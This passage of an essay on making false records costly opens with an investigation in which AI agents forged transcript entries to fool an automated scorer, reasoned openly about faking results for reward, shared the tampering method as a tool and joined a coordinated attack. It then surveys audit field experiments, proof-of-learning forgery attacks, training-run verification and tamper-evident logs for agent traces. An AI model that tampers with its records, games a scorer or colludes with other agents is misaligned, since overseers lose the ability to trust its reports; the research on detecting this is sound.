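Some agents succeeded by finding a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7 per cent of some 1,300 transcripts. All the false entries they noticed were small trials, but they warned that more extensive tampering would have been harder to detect. The agents could not hide the steps for setting up the deception, and the investigators saw no sign that any had managed to erase earlier entries. A checker who read such a transcript from the beginning could therefore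 find the preparations, while one who read only the last part might believe the false entries. A tamper-evident log would not have solved this problem, because the entries were already false when the software recorded them.

Developing the method took many agents a lot of work, and some apparently crashed their own machines along the way. The agents then packaged the method as a tool and shared it, so others could use it with much less effort. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a trace being hard to forge, because the difficulty may protect the trace only until one group of agents has overcome it.

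OpenAI had not set up the scorer to read transcripts, but the agents believed that it did. This belief did not make them honest, and some responded by learning to tamper with the evidence.

Their chains of thought also show that misreporting for a reward can be deliberate deceit. Some agents wrote about faking a transcript to get a passing score. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the plans for tampering always targeted the automated scorer, never human readers. The agents made little effort to hide this reasoning.

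The number of agents did little to stop the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board shortly beforehand quickly joined in. Hundreds of copies of a few models may all respond to the same argument in the same way, whereas the accomplice model assumes that each person who knows a secret is a separate risk. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing in order to gather information for the others, so a threat to mark down individual offenders might not have deterred them.

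The investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models tested. In one case, an AI reader described a deceptive act without making it clear that the act was deceptive. A second AI system reviewed the description and suggested that it might have made the act sound too serious. The investigators found no evidence that either system had understated the deception on purpose, but a second review won't correct the first if both are lenient in the same way.

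OpenAI set the dates and questions for the investigation and supplied most of the data, but some of the evidence came from outside its systems. Hugging Face reported, in an account that neither the agents nor OpenAI wrote, that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The transcripts showed the agents losing access at that time.

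## Field experiments on checks that do not need forgery to be costly

Investigations into false records show how particular people or agents were caught, but not how many others would have been honest under different rules. Researchers can study that by comparing people whose rules change with people whose rules stay the same. Several studies have done this for pollution audits, teachers' attendance, truck drivers' hours and tax returns. False reports had been easy to write in all these settings, and the rule changes did not rely on demanding more paperwork.

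### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Under the original system, each factory chose its own auditor and paid him directly. The auditor had to visit in three seasons, sample the waste water and the boiler chimney emissions, and report the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports, but the board, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

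The prices suggest why. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, and factories in the old system paid about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. An auditor who made a profit at 10,000 rupees had therefore spent less than a quarter of what a proper audit cost. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reports that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or given up auditing because they could not do it both accurately and profitably.

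In 2009 and 2010 the researchers and the board tried a new system at 233 factories, chosen at random from 473 in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not replace him.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever he reported.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later.
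4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories in the old system, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the board. This let the researchers compare reports with independent measurements under both systems. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

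| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checkers put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' "within the limit" readings over back-checkers', all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 percentage points |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

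Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The back-checkers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Apparently the auditors had invented figures for some clean factories too, because writing a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring the dust.

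The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a factory in the new system. Since a firm is equally honest and equally wealthy wherever it works, the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest firms or making firms richer.

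### Which of the four changes mattered

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system got the whole package. The researchers had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they thought that some parts would do little alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher pay and still report falsely. An auditor who faced back-checks but still depended on factories for work would still gain from being known as lenient.

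The pollution that auditors reported in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began at the start of the second. This is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else that changed for these factories at the same time could also explain the jump. There is weaker evidence that back-checks mattered by themselves. Auditors reported more accurately at factories in the old system after a recent back-check on one of their clients, perhaps because they realised that these factories could be back-checked too.

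The bonus was probably too small to satisfy the deterrence condition alone. Duflo and colleagues estimated that measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per factory than the old practice did. An auditor who kept inventing readings would have saved that amount and lost at most 17,500 rupees in pay, the gap between the top and bottom rates. Reports had also improved in the first year, when there was no bonus or announced penalty. Auditors may have feared losing future assignments or their certificates, and those who invented readings were very likely to face a back-check. If each visit had a 20 per cent chance of a back-check by the colleges, an auditor who made 12 visits would have had a 93 per cent chance of at least one.

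A separate part of the trial tested whether the board could reduce pollution simply by inspecting more often. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, roughly doubling inspections, from two to four a year, had no statistically significant effect. They suggested that an inspection was still several steps away from a punishment.

### Cleaner water, and three ways to escape

About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research centre that Duflo co-founded, reports a 28 per cent fall in air and water pollutants. But the improvement was mostly in water pollution, and the small difference in air pollution could have been due to chance.

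The number of readings within the legal limits hardly changed either, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. Penalties help explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent when the excess was less than half the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think these readings were genuine.

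Making false documents effortless to produce would have made little difference to the new system, because an auditor could already invent a number just below the limit in seconds. A language model could write the rest of the audit, including a plausible account of the factory's equipment, but the auditor could not use it to learn what a college technician would find in the waste water ten days later. He had to commit to a reading before he knew whether anyone would repeat it.

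The arrangement could still fail if factories or auditors bribed the back-checkers. Duflo and colleagues warned that such collusion might weaken the results over a period longer than two years. Factories also knew the dates of ordinary audits in advance, so they could run their cleaning equipment on those days and give an honest auditor an unrepresentative sample. Withholding a report is even easier than forging one, and roughly 30 per cent of factories under each system sent in no audit, often without punishment.

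Gujarat changed its rules in 2015, and software now assigns auditors across the state at random. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also call for random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary from an exam-coaching company. By the researchers' reasoning, random assignment needs support from the other changes, because a randomly assigned auditor still has a reason to invent results if his fee does not cover the laboratory tests.

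### Teachers, cameras and pay

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, runs village schools with one teacher each, so a school closes whenever its teacher stays away. In August 2003, before the charity changed anything, 44 per cent of the teachers were absent when researchers visited unannounced. The charity had tried scolding absent teachers and threatening to dismiss them, but the schools were remote and its staff could rarely visit.

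*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports an experiment in which teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools received a camera, and a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. Heavy tape covered the buttons that set the date and time, and a seal would show any tampering with them. A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. Pay started at 500 rupees a month and rose by 50 for each valid day after the tenth, so a teacher with 20 valid days earned 1,000. At 56 comparison schools, teachers earned 1,000 rupees a month however often they came.

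Over the next 30 months, researchers made a surprise visit to every school each month. They found 21 per cent of teachers absent at the schools with cameras and 42 per cent at the others. These visits did not affect anyone's pay, and they measured absence independently of the photographs.

The teachers with cameras also had a different pay scheme, so a simple comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of the pay. The researchers tried to separate them with a statistical model. A teacher who has worked only two days by the 25th of the month can no longer reach ten days, so he earns nothing extra by coming in. On the first of the next month, each day of work again brings him closer to a bonus. The researchers used the change in attendance around such dates to estimate how strongly teachers responded to money, and concluded that the pay scheme could explain the whole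 difference in attendance. When they set the bonus to zero, the model closely predicted attendance at the schools without cameras.

This suggests cameras alone would have achieved little, at least where nobody acted on what they recorded. But the bonus could not have worked without cameras or some other reliable record. If teachers had recorded their own attendance, a bonus for each day would have rewarded false entries as well as days worked.

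A teacher could try to cheat by gathering eight children for a photograph, leaving, and gathering them again five hours later. This would save him little, because he would already have made the journey and would have to come back. Still, the photographs did not show what happened in between. On surprise visits, the researchers found that teachers at open schools were as likely to be teaching whether or not the school had a camera. Pupils at the camera schools also scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests after a year.

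The scheme would fail today if teachers could submit images from their own phones, because an image generator could fake the teacher, the children and the time. The charity collected the film from cameras it had sealed itself, so a forger would have had to put a false scene in front of the lens or tamper with the camera. No teacher tampered with the clock during the trial. Another weakness was that teachers received credit for days when their camera was broken if they reported the fault within 48 hours. Honest teachers needed this protection, but a teacher who wanted a day off could have damaged the camera.

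### Truck drivers who ran out of hours

American truck drivers may drive only a limited number of hours before they must rest. They used to record these hours on paper, so a driver who had driven too long could write down fewer hours. From December 2017, federal rules required most of them to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves.

In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied how drivers reacted to the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate. They combined millions of driver inspections with federal crash records from January 2017 to September 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. The researchers explained in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* that the most serious breaches of the hours rules fell by roughly 36 per cent soon after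 the mandate took effect, and by more than half once inspectors enforced it strictly.

The Department of Transportation predicted in 2015 that the monitoring devices would prevent 1,844 crashes a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Instead, crashes rose by 11.6 per cent among self-employed drivers and 9 per cent among companies with two to 20 trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Inspectors also recorded more unsafe driving, including speeding, with the largest increases at small and medium-sized companies that had not used the devices before.

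The researchers' explanation is that drivers hurried because they could no longer leave extra hours out of a paper log. Suppose a driver may spend 11 hours at the wheel and has a 690-mile job, which takes eleven and a half hours at an average of 60 miles an hour. On paper, he could drive the extra half-hour and not record it. With the device, he can stop 30 miles short or finish by averaging nearly 63 miles an hour. Many drivers earn more by covering more miles, so they have a reason to speed up. Like the nuclear operators whose rounds did not fit into their shifts, the drivers got no extra time from a more accurate log.

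The researchers compared small companies with large ones, many of which already had the devices, before and after the rule took effect. Because this was not a randomised trial, some of the crashes attributed to the devices might have happened anyway, for example if freight became busier in 2018 and small companies took on more inexperienced drivers. Speeding would be a more convincing explanation if the drivers who had broken the hours rules most often were also the ones who began to speed.

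The study's term for the shift is offence displacement, meaning that people who can no longer break one rule break another instead. The teachers in Rajasthan had less reason to do this, because teaching took little extra effort once they had spent the day at school, whereas a truck driver who obeyed the hours rules could lose income unless he drove faster.

Easy forgery does not threaten the part of the log that the device writes. A driver can have software produce a perfect paper log, but an inspector will look at the device. The driver still enters some information himself, however. If he spends three hours loading the truck and records them as rest, the engine data will not contradict the entry, because the truck was parked either way.

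Device manufacturers can also make forgery possible. When the rule took effect, they certified their own products as meeting the federal standard. If a manufacturer let customers change their recorded hours, drivers would again control the record, and inspectors would need to compare it with something else, such as fuel receipts, motorway tolls or the times at which a warehouse logged the truck's arrival. Sealing the device in each truck would not help if the fault were in the manufacturer's software.

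### Sales that two firms report

Value added tax (VAT) gives a government two reports of the same sale from firms with opposite interests. If the rate is 20 per cent and a mill sells cloth worth 1,000 to a shirt maker, the mill collects 200 in tax and owes it to the government, while the shirt maker deducts the same 200 from the tax on its own sales. If the mill hides the sale, the shirt maker's claim for 200 will contradict the mill's tax return.

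If the two firms agreed to leave the cloth sale off their records, the shirt maker would lose a deduction worth exactly what the mill gained, so they would gain nothing overall unless the shirt maker also hid its shirt sales. Hiding those is easiest when it sells to the public for cash, because shoppers cannot deduct the tax and have little use for a receipt. If the shirts sell for 1,500, hiding both stages saves the two firms 300 in total.

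Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested the value of this paper trail in two randomised experiments among more than 400,000 Chilean firms. Announcing extra monitoring had less effect on how firms reported sales with a paper trail than on how they reported other sales. She interprets this as a sign that firms were already reporting the documented sales more honestly because the paper trail deterred cheating.

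This reading is plausible, but firms may react less to a threat without being more honest. A firm that has agreed with a buyer to hide a sale cannot easily start reporting it alone, so collusion could also explain the smaller response in documented sales. The other experiment suggests that the paper trail had not made every supplier honest, because when the authorities tightened enforcement on firms, the firms' suppliers also became more compliant.

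A VoxDev review of research on taxation notes that accomplices who are business partners may talk, just as employees may. A mill that hides sales to some of its 80 customers needs each of those customers to stay silent, but any of them might want to claim a tax deduction for the purchase.

An AI program could write the shirt maker a thousand invoices for cloth it never bought. If the tax authority compares returns, each false invoice also needs a seller that reports the sale and owes the tax. The forger can supply one by registering a company, having it issue the invoices, and closing it before the tax falls due. So the check depends on how carefully the authority verifies new companies and how quickly it compares the returns, because the seller may no longer exist a year later.

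### When the false figure moves to another line

VAT returns let a tax authority compare two firms' reports of the same sale, but a tax on profits also depends on costs, and outsiders may not report all of those. *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), by Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal, studies this situation in Ecuador. The country's tax authority had compared firms' declared revenue with information from other sources and wrote to firms that seemed to have declared too little.

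Many of the firms that amended their returns raised their declared revenue, and when the letter included the figure from other sources, they tended to match it. But they also raised their declared costs by almost as much, so the government collected little extra tax. For example, a firm that had declared sales of 600 and costs of 500 might learn that others had reported 1,000 in sales, and then declare sales of 1,000 and costs of 880. Its sales would match the outside records, but its taxable profit would rise by only 20, instead of the 400 it would have risen if declared costs had stayed at 500.

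Some of the added costs may have been real. A firm that hides sales may also leave out the cost of the materials that went into them, because high costs would make its low reported sales look suspicious. But real costs could explain the pattern only if they equaled nearly all of the hidden revenue, which would mean the firms had been hiding sales that made hardly any profit.

An AI program that can write free false receipts for the extra costs would make this kind of evasion easier. The check on revenue would still work, but it would protect less of the tax. The authority could check costs too by asking suppliers what they had sold, although a firm could then claim more purchases from small traders who file no returns. Or it could tax sales instead of profits, so that firms would gain nothing by inventing costs. That would be unfair to a business with thin margins, which would pay the same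 tax as a more profitable business with equal sales.

The letters also told firms the outside figure before they amended their returns, so a dishonest firm could adjust its reported sales to match and then report whatever costs it needed. In Gujarat, auditors submitted their readings without seeing the back-checks. If Ecuador's authority had asked for a full correction without revealing its figure, a dishonest firm would have had to guess how much the authority knew. An honest firm would also have faced more uncertainty, especially if the outside figure was wrong and the firm had no chance to explain why.

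## Time-stamps, commitments and proofs of training

Auditors in Gujarat had to submit their readings before anyone repeated the measurements. Computer scientists can enforce that order with a commitment, which fixes the content of a record before its author knows what others will check. They have also tried to implement the strong version of the claim in software, by designing a record of AI training that would cost at least as much to forge as the training itself.

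### A record meant to cost as much as the work

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in thousands of small steps. Each step runs a batch of examples through the model and changes the weights slightly to reduce its errors. Training is expensive, but the result is only a file, which a thief could copy and claim as his own work. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way for developers to prove that they had done the training.

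The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. It also records the order of the data, along with settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps with the same data, and compares her result with the next checkpoint. She also tests whether the first checkpoint looks random, because training normally starts from random weights. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that his random starting weights happened to be good. A developer who starts from an existing model has to supply the proof for that model too.

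Jia and colleagues define a dishonest spoof as a proof that passes verification and costs less than the training. In a secure scheme,

expected cost of honest training ≤ expected cost of any forgery,

which is the strong version of the claim written as a formula. They argued that a thief would gain nothing by working backwards from the finished weights, because each backward step requires at least as much computing as a training step.

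A verifier who repeated all the training would spend as much as the developer, so she checks only part of it. If a share *q* of the steps is false and she checks *n* steps at random, her chance of finding at least one false step is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 5 per cent of the steps in a record are false, 60 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, almost regardless of the record's length. If only 1 per cent are false, 60 checks have a 45 per cent chance, and the checker needs 299 to reach 95 per cent. But a forger who fakes only 1 per cent of the steps saves only about 1 per cent of the work.

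This calculation assumes that the verifier recognises every false step she checks and that the forger can't predict which steps she will choose. If she recognises only half of the false steps she checks, her 60 checks find the 5 per cent forgery 78 per cent of the time. Both assumptions turned out to be weak for proof-of-learning.

### Two cheap ways to pass

Repeating a training run does not reproduce exactly the same weights, because hardware and low-level software carry out the calculations slightly differently each time. Jia and colleagues repeated a run of 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The copy was almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would be. When they repeated one step at a time, the error was about 0.1 per cent of that distance. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training and tolerate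 small differences.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), including all seven of the original researchers, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* how a forger could exploit this tolerance. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0 and has the value 1 in the stolen model, and a verifier tolerates errors up to 0.01. The forger writes 1,000 checkpoints, each raising the weight by 0.001, and records a learning rate of almost zero. When the verifier repeats a step, the weight hardly moves, so her result is only about 0.001 from the next checkpoint and she accepts it. She could check all 1,000 and accept every one, although the forger did no training.

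The other attack exploited how the verifier chose what to check. Jia and colleagues had told the verifier to check the largest changes in each pass through the data, because they expected a forger to need large jumps to reach the stolen weights. Fang and colleagues made five large, genuine changes in each pass and filled the gaps with smaller invented ones, so a verifier who checked the five largest never checked an invented one.

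Suppose a pass has 390 steps, with a checkpoint after every ten. The forger does 50 steps of real training (13 per cent), the same number that the verifier repeats. Equity Funding's staff saved labour in a similar way by forging only the files that auditors asked to see. If the verifier chose at random and could recognise an invented change, a single check would expose this forgery 87 per cent of the time.

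Fang and colleagues also found a better rule for the tolerance, which compares the error with the size of the change in the weights. In the example with one weight, the recomputed change is almost zero, so an error of 0.001 is large by comparison and the forgery fails. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop new ones.

They had less success finding a genuine training path to the stolen weights. In one test they looked for any training image that would move an unrelated model closer to the stolen one, and found none. The original argument that training is hard to retrace may therefore be right. But a forger doesn't have to retrace the training if the verifier will accept something easier to produce, and nobody has listed all the easier forgeries that a verifier might accept.

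### Making forgery unprofitable instead

In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) aimed to make cheating unprofitable, even if it remained possible, which is closer to the middle version of the claim. In their scheme, people train models for rewards from a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly.

The trainer first posts a hash of every checkpoint. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and altering the file changes the code. The verifier then chooses stages at random and asks for their checkpoints, which must match the posted hashes, so the trainer can't wait to see which stages she wants and compute only those.

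Suppose the reward is 100 and the training costs 80. A trainer who skips a tenth of the stages saves 8. If the verifier checks one stage, she has a 10 per cent chance of catching him, and he then loses the reward, so his average loss is 10. If he skips half the stages, he saves 40 and loses 50 on average. Cheating leaves him worse off on average in both cases, even without a fine, because the chance of detection rises in proportion to the saving. When several trainers race for one reward, the verifier needs more checks, since a cheat finishes sooner and is more likely to win.

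The trainer also has to derive his random choices, such as the order of the data, from a number that depends on his identity and on the latest entries in the ledger. Nobody can predict this number, so a record he prepared in advance will not match it. A record copied from somebody else will not match either.

Zhao and colleagues expect the shared random number to let the verifier reproduce each stage exactly, which would remove the tolerance that forgers exploited. This may be optimistic, because Jia and colleagues also fixed the data order and the hardware still made their runs drift apart. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that machines round numbers differently and suggest using high precision with a very small tolerance.

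They also considered why a verifier would bother to check. If the scheme works and nobody cheats, she can approve every record without reading it and always be right. They propose including harmless deviations in the records and paying her for finding them. The manager at River Bend who stuck a yellow placard on an alarm panel was testing his operators in much the same way.

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, proposed another way to settle disputes over who owns a model. The verifier uses a program to construct data that would produce the recorded path, then trains new models on those data. If the path is genuine, the new models should do well on real test examples. In experiments, the method distinguished the owner from forgers who used the known attacks. But the verifier picks the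 claimant whose record gives the best result, so the method is less useful when only one party has submitted a record.

Later proposals have not settled the matter. *PoLO* (2025) describes a scheme that embeds a chain of hidden marks in the weights during training. It reports that forging a record takes 1.1 to 4 times as much effort as producing one honestly, and that verification takes 1.5 to 10 per cent as much effort as training. This meets the strong version for the attacks tested. At the lower end, however, an attack that needed 10 per cent less effort would take less effort than training. *OVIG* (2026) proposes to verify training through gradient signals, which relate to the direction in which each step moves the weights.

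Cryptographers can also prove that a computation was correct without anyone repeating any of it. Zhao and colleagues estimate that such proofs add an overhead of 1,000 times or more in machine learning, which is far too much for a large training run.

### Committing before the final model exists

A high cost of forgery may not deter a forger who isn't trying to save work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) considers how governments could check whether developers obey rules on large training runs, such as a ban on certain data. A developer who breaks such a rule has done the training but wants to hide what kind it was, and may be willing to spend twice what the training cost on a false record.

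In Shavit's proposal, AI chips would save a snapshot of the weights in their memory at random moments and store its hash. The developer would later have to supply a training transcript, meaning the data, settings and checkpoints that led to the snapshot. If the developer could write the transcript afterwards, it could start from the snapshot and search for innocent data and settings that seemed to lead to it. Fang's forger did this by making a line of false checkpoints towards weights he already had.

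Shavit suggests blocking this by making the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts. Suppose a chip stores a hash of them on 1 March and takes a snapshot of the weights on 20 March. To hide training on forbidden data, the developer would need to have committed on 1 March to an innocent list of data and settings that led to the weights in the snapshot. It could not have written that list by working backwards from the weights, because they did not exist yet.

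The argument fails if the developer has already trained the model secretly elsewhere, because it then knows where the false path must end. Shavit proposes a register of who owns each chip, to make secret training harder. Another safeguard, borrowed from Zhao and colleagues, would be to require the developer to use an unpredictable number published on, say, 1 March, so that a model trained in February would not match.

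Shavit presents early commitment as promising but unproven, and does not see how to extend it to online reinforcement learning, in which a model's own behaviour produces its training data during training. The developer could commit to each batch of data as it appears, which would stop it from rewriting the batch later. But the developer would already know the current weights when choosing the batch, and so could steer the result more easily.

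In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor checks each step during training, soon after the trainer takes it, to catch hidden backdoors early. She sets her tolerance by running the training several times with different random choices and measuring how much the results vary. A trainer who has to submit each step before taking the next has little chance to revise earlier ones, but the auditor must keep up throughout training.

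### How to date a document

Cryptographic time-stamping makes later changes to a record detectable, but it doesn't try to make a false record harder to write. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta introduced the method in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), using the laboratory notebook as their model. They pointed out that tampering with a notebook's sewn-in pages or dated entries leaves traces, whereas anyone can alter a digital file without leaving any.

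In their scheme, a scientist sends a hash of the document to a time-stamping service, which adds the date and signs the result. The service never sees the document. To stop the service itself from backdating anything, each certificate also contains a hash of information from the one before, so the certificates form a chain.

A simple code can show how the chain works. Suppose a technician weighs a rat on three days. To get each new code, she multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the weight in grams, and keeps the last three digits. She starts from 100. On Monday the rat weighs 312 grams, so she calculates 100 × 31 + 312 = 3,412, and the code is 412. Later, somebody changes Tuesday's weight from 315 to 335 grams.

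| Day | Original weight | Original code | Weight after the change | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 312 | 412 | 312 | 412 |
| Tuesday | 315 | 087 | 335 | 107 |
| Wednesday | 309 | 006 | 309 | 626 |

A colleague who wrote down Wednesday's code, 006, can now tell that something has changed, even if she never saw Tuesday's entry. The forger can defeat this toy code by also changing Wednesday's weight to 689 grams, which makes the final code 006 again. With a good modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

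The chain also depends on the colleague, because a laboratory that keeps the only copy of the codes can change Tuesday's weight and instantly recompute everything after it. The new chain will be internally consistent. Haber and Stornetta's service therefore gives its certificates to many customers, whose copies would not match a rewritten chain. Surety, a company they later founded, printed a hash in The New York Times every week. If someone outside the laboratory had held such a code for Thereza Imanishi-Kari's notebook pages, nobody would have needed to date them from their ink.

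Haber and Stornetta also proposed a version without a central service, in which the document's hash determines which people have to sign and date it, so the author cannot choose them. But if one person in 100 is an accomplice and the rule requires three signatures, about one document in a million will draw three accomplices. A program could try a million slightly different wordings in seconds to find one that does. With ten signatures, the chance falls to one in 10<sup>20</sup>, and this search is no longer practical.

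Time-stamping does rely on one kind of forgery being difficult, because it would fail if someone could easily find two documents with the same hash. People can now do this with older hash functions such as MD5, so archives sometimes need fresh time-stamps made with newer functions. But the difficulty lies in a mathematical search, so being able to write a million plausible laboratory notes does not help a language model find one that matches an old hash.

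### Logs and sensors

The same chain can protect an inspection log or an AI agent's execution trace. Each new entry includes a hash of the one before, and the logging software regularly sends the latest hash to a computer that the agent cannot reach. An agent that gains control of the log can then rewrite unnoticed only the entries made since the last hash was sent, which cover at most a minute if the software sends one every minute and up to a day if it sends one daily.

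Cutting entries off the end of a log is harder to notice than changing one in the middle, because the remaining hashes still match. To detect the cut, the outside computer needs a record of how recent the last entry should be. Whoever keeps the log could also show one version to an auditor and another to a customer. The auditor and the customer can catch this by comparing their latest hashes.

A sensor can sign its own readings with a secret key. A thermometer in a vaccine refrigerator, for example, might sign the temperature every five minutes. A pharmacist whose refrigerator has broken down can then no longer fake a reading by typing "4 °C" into the log. But he can move the thermometer to a working refrigerator, where it will keep producing genuine signed readings. A seal that attaches the thermometer to the first refrigerator would help, as would a second sensor that someone else controls.

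An opponent might also extract a chip's key and sign whatever he likes. Shavit expects that a well-funded opponent with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, though usually by damaging it in ways that an inspector could find. His plan therefore has inspectors physically examine randomly chosen chips. He estimates that, with ten million chips worldwide, it would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> calculations within 30 days. About 232 inspectors could do that, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

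### A genuine date on a false record

A time-stamp proves that a record existed at a certain time and that nobody has changed it since. Like a notebook's binding, it does not prove that the record was true.

Time-stamping would still have made one part of the fraud at Industrial Bio-Test harder. Paul Wright made up missing weights after the study, when he could choose numbers that suited the report. A forger who has to commit to his records every evening doesn't yet know which rats will die or what an outside pathologist will find. He is therefore more likely to be caught, but only if a later result that he doesn't control could contradict him.

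A forger can get around even this if he is allowed to commit to many records and reveal only one. Suppose a consultant wants to prove that he can predict whether drug trials will succeed. Ten trials have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations of success and failure. He has a program write a detailed report for each combination and time-stamps them all. When the results come out, he publishes the one report that matches all ten and deletes the rest. Its time-stamp is genuine, and the hashes of the other 1,023 reveal nothing about their contents.

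If each report took an hour to write by hand, this trick would have taken about six months of full-time work. The labour of writing gave some protection against it, but AI removes that protection.

A reader can detect the trick if she knows how many commitments the consultant made. A public register could list all of them under his name, require him to open every one by a fixed date, and count any he leaves closed as wrong. It could also accept only one prediction from each person for each question. Or it could charge a deposit of 100 for each report and return it only if the prediction is right, so that covering every combination would cost him 102,300. The deposit deters him only if a reputation for perfect foresight is worth less to him than that.

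The more detailed a record is, the harder it is to commit to every possible version in advance. If a pollution auditor must commit to 20 readings, and each could plausibly fall into any of ten ranges, there are 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, too many for any program to write. A dishonest auditor could still improve his chances by committing to a few thousand combinations and revealing the one closest to the back-check. The regulator should therefore accept only one report from each auditor, even when the records are detailed.

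Limits of this kind depend on knowing who is making each commitment. On a ledger that accepts anonymous entries, the consultant can pose as 1,024 people, each making a single prediction. The register needs someone to check identities, as the public officer in Perugia did when his clerk wrote down who would keep each merchant's books.
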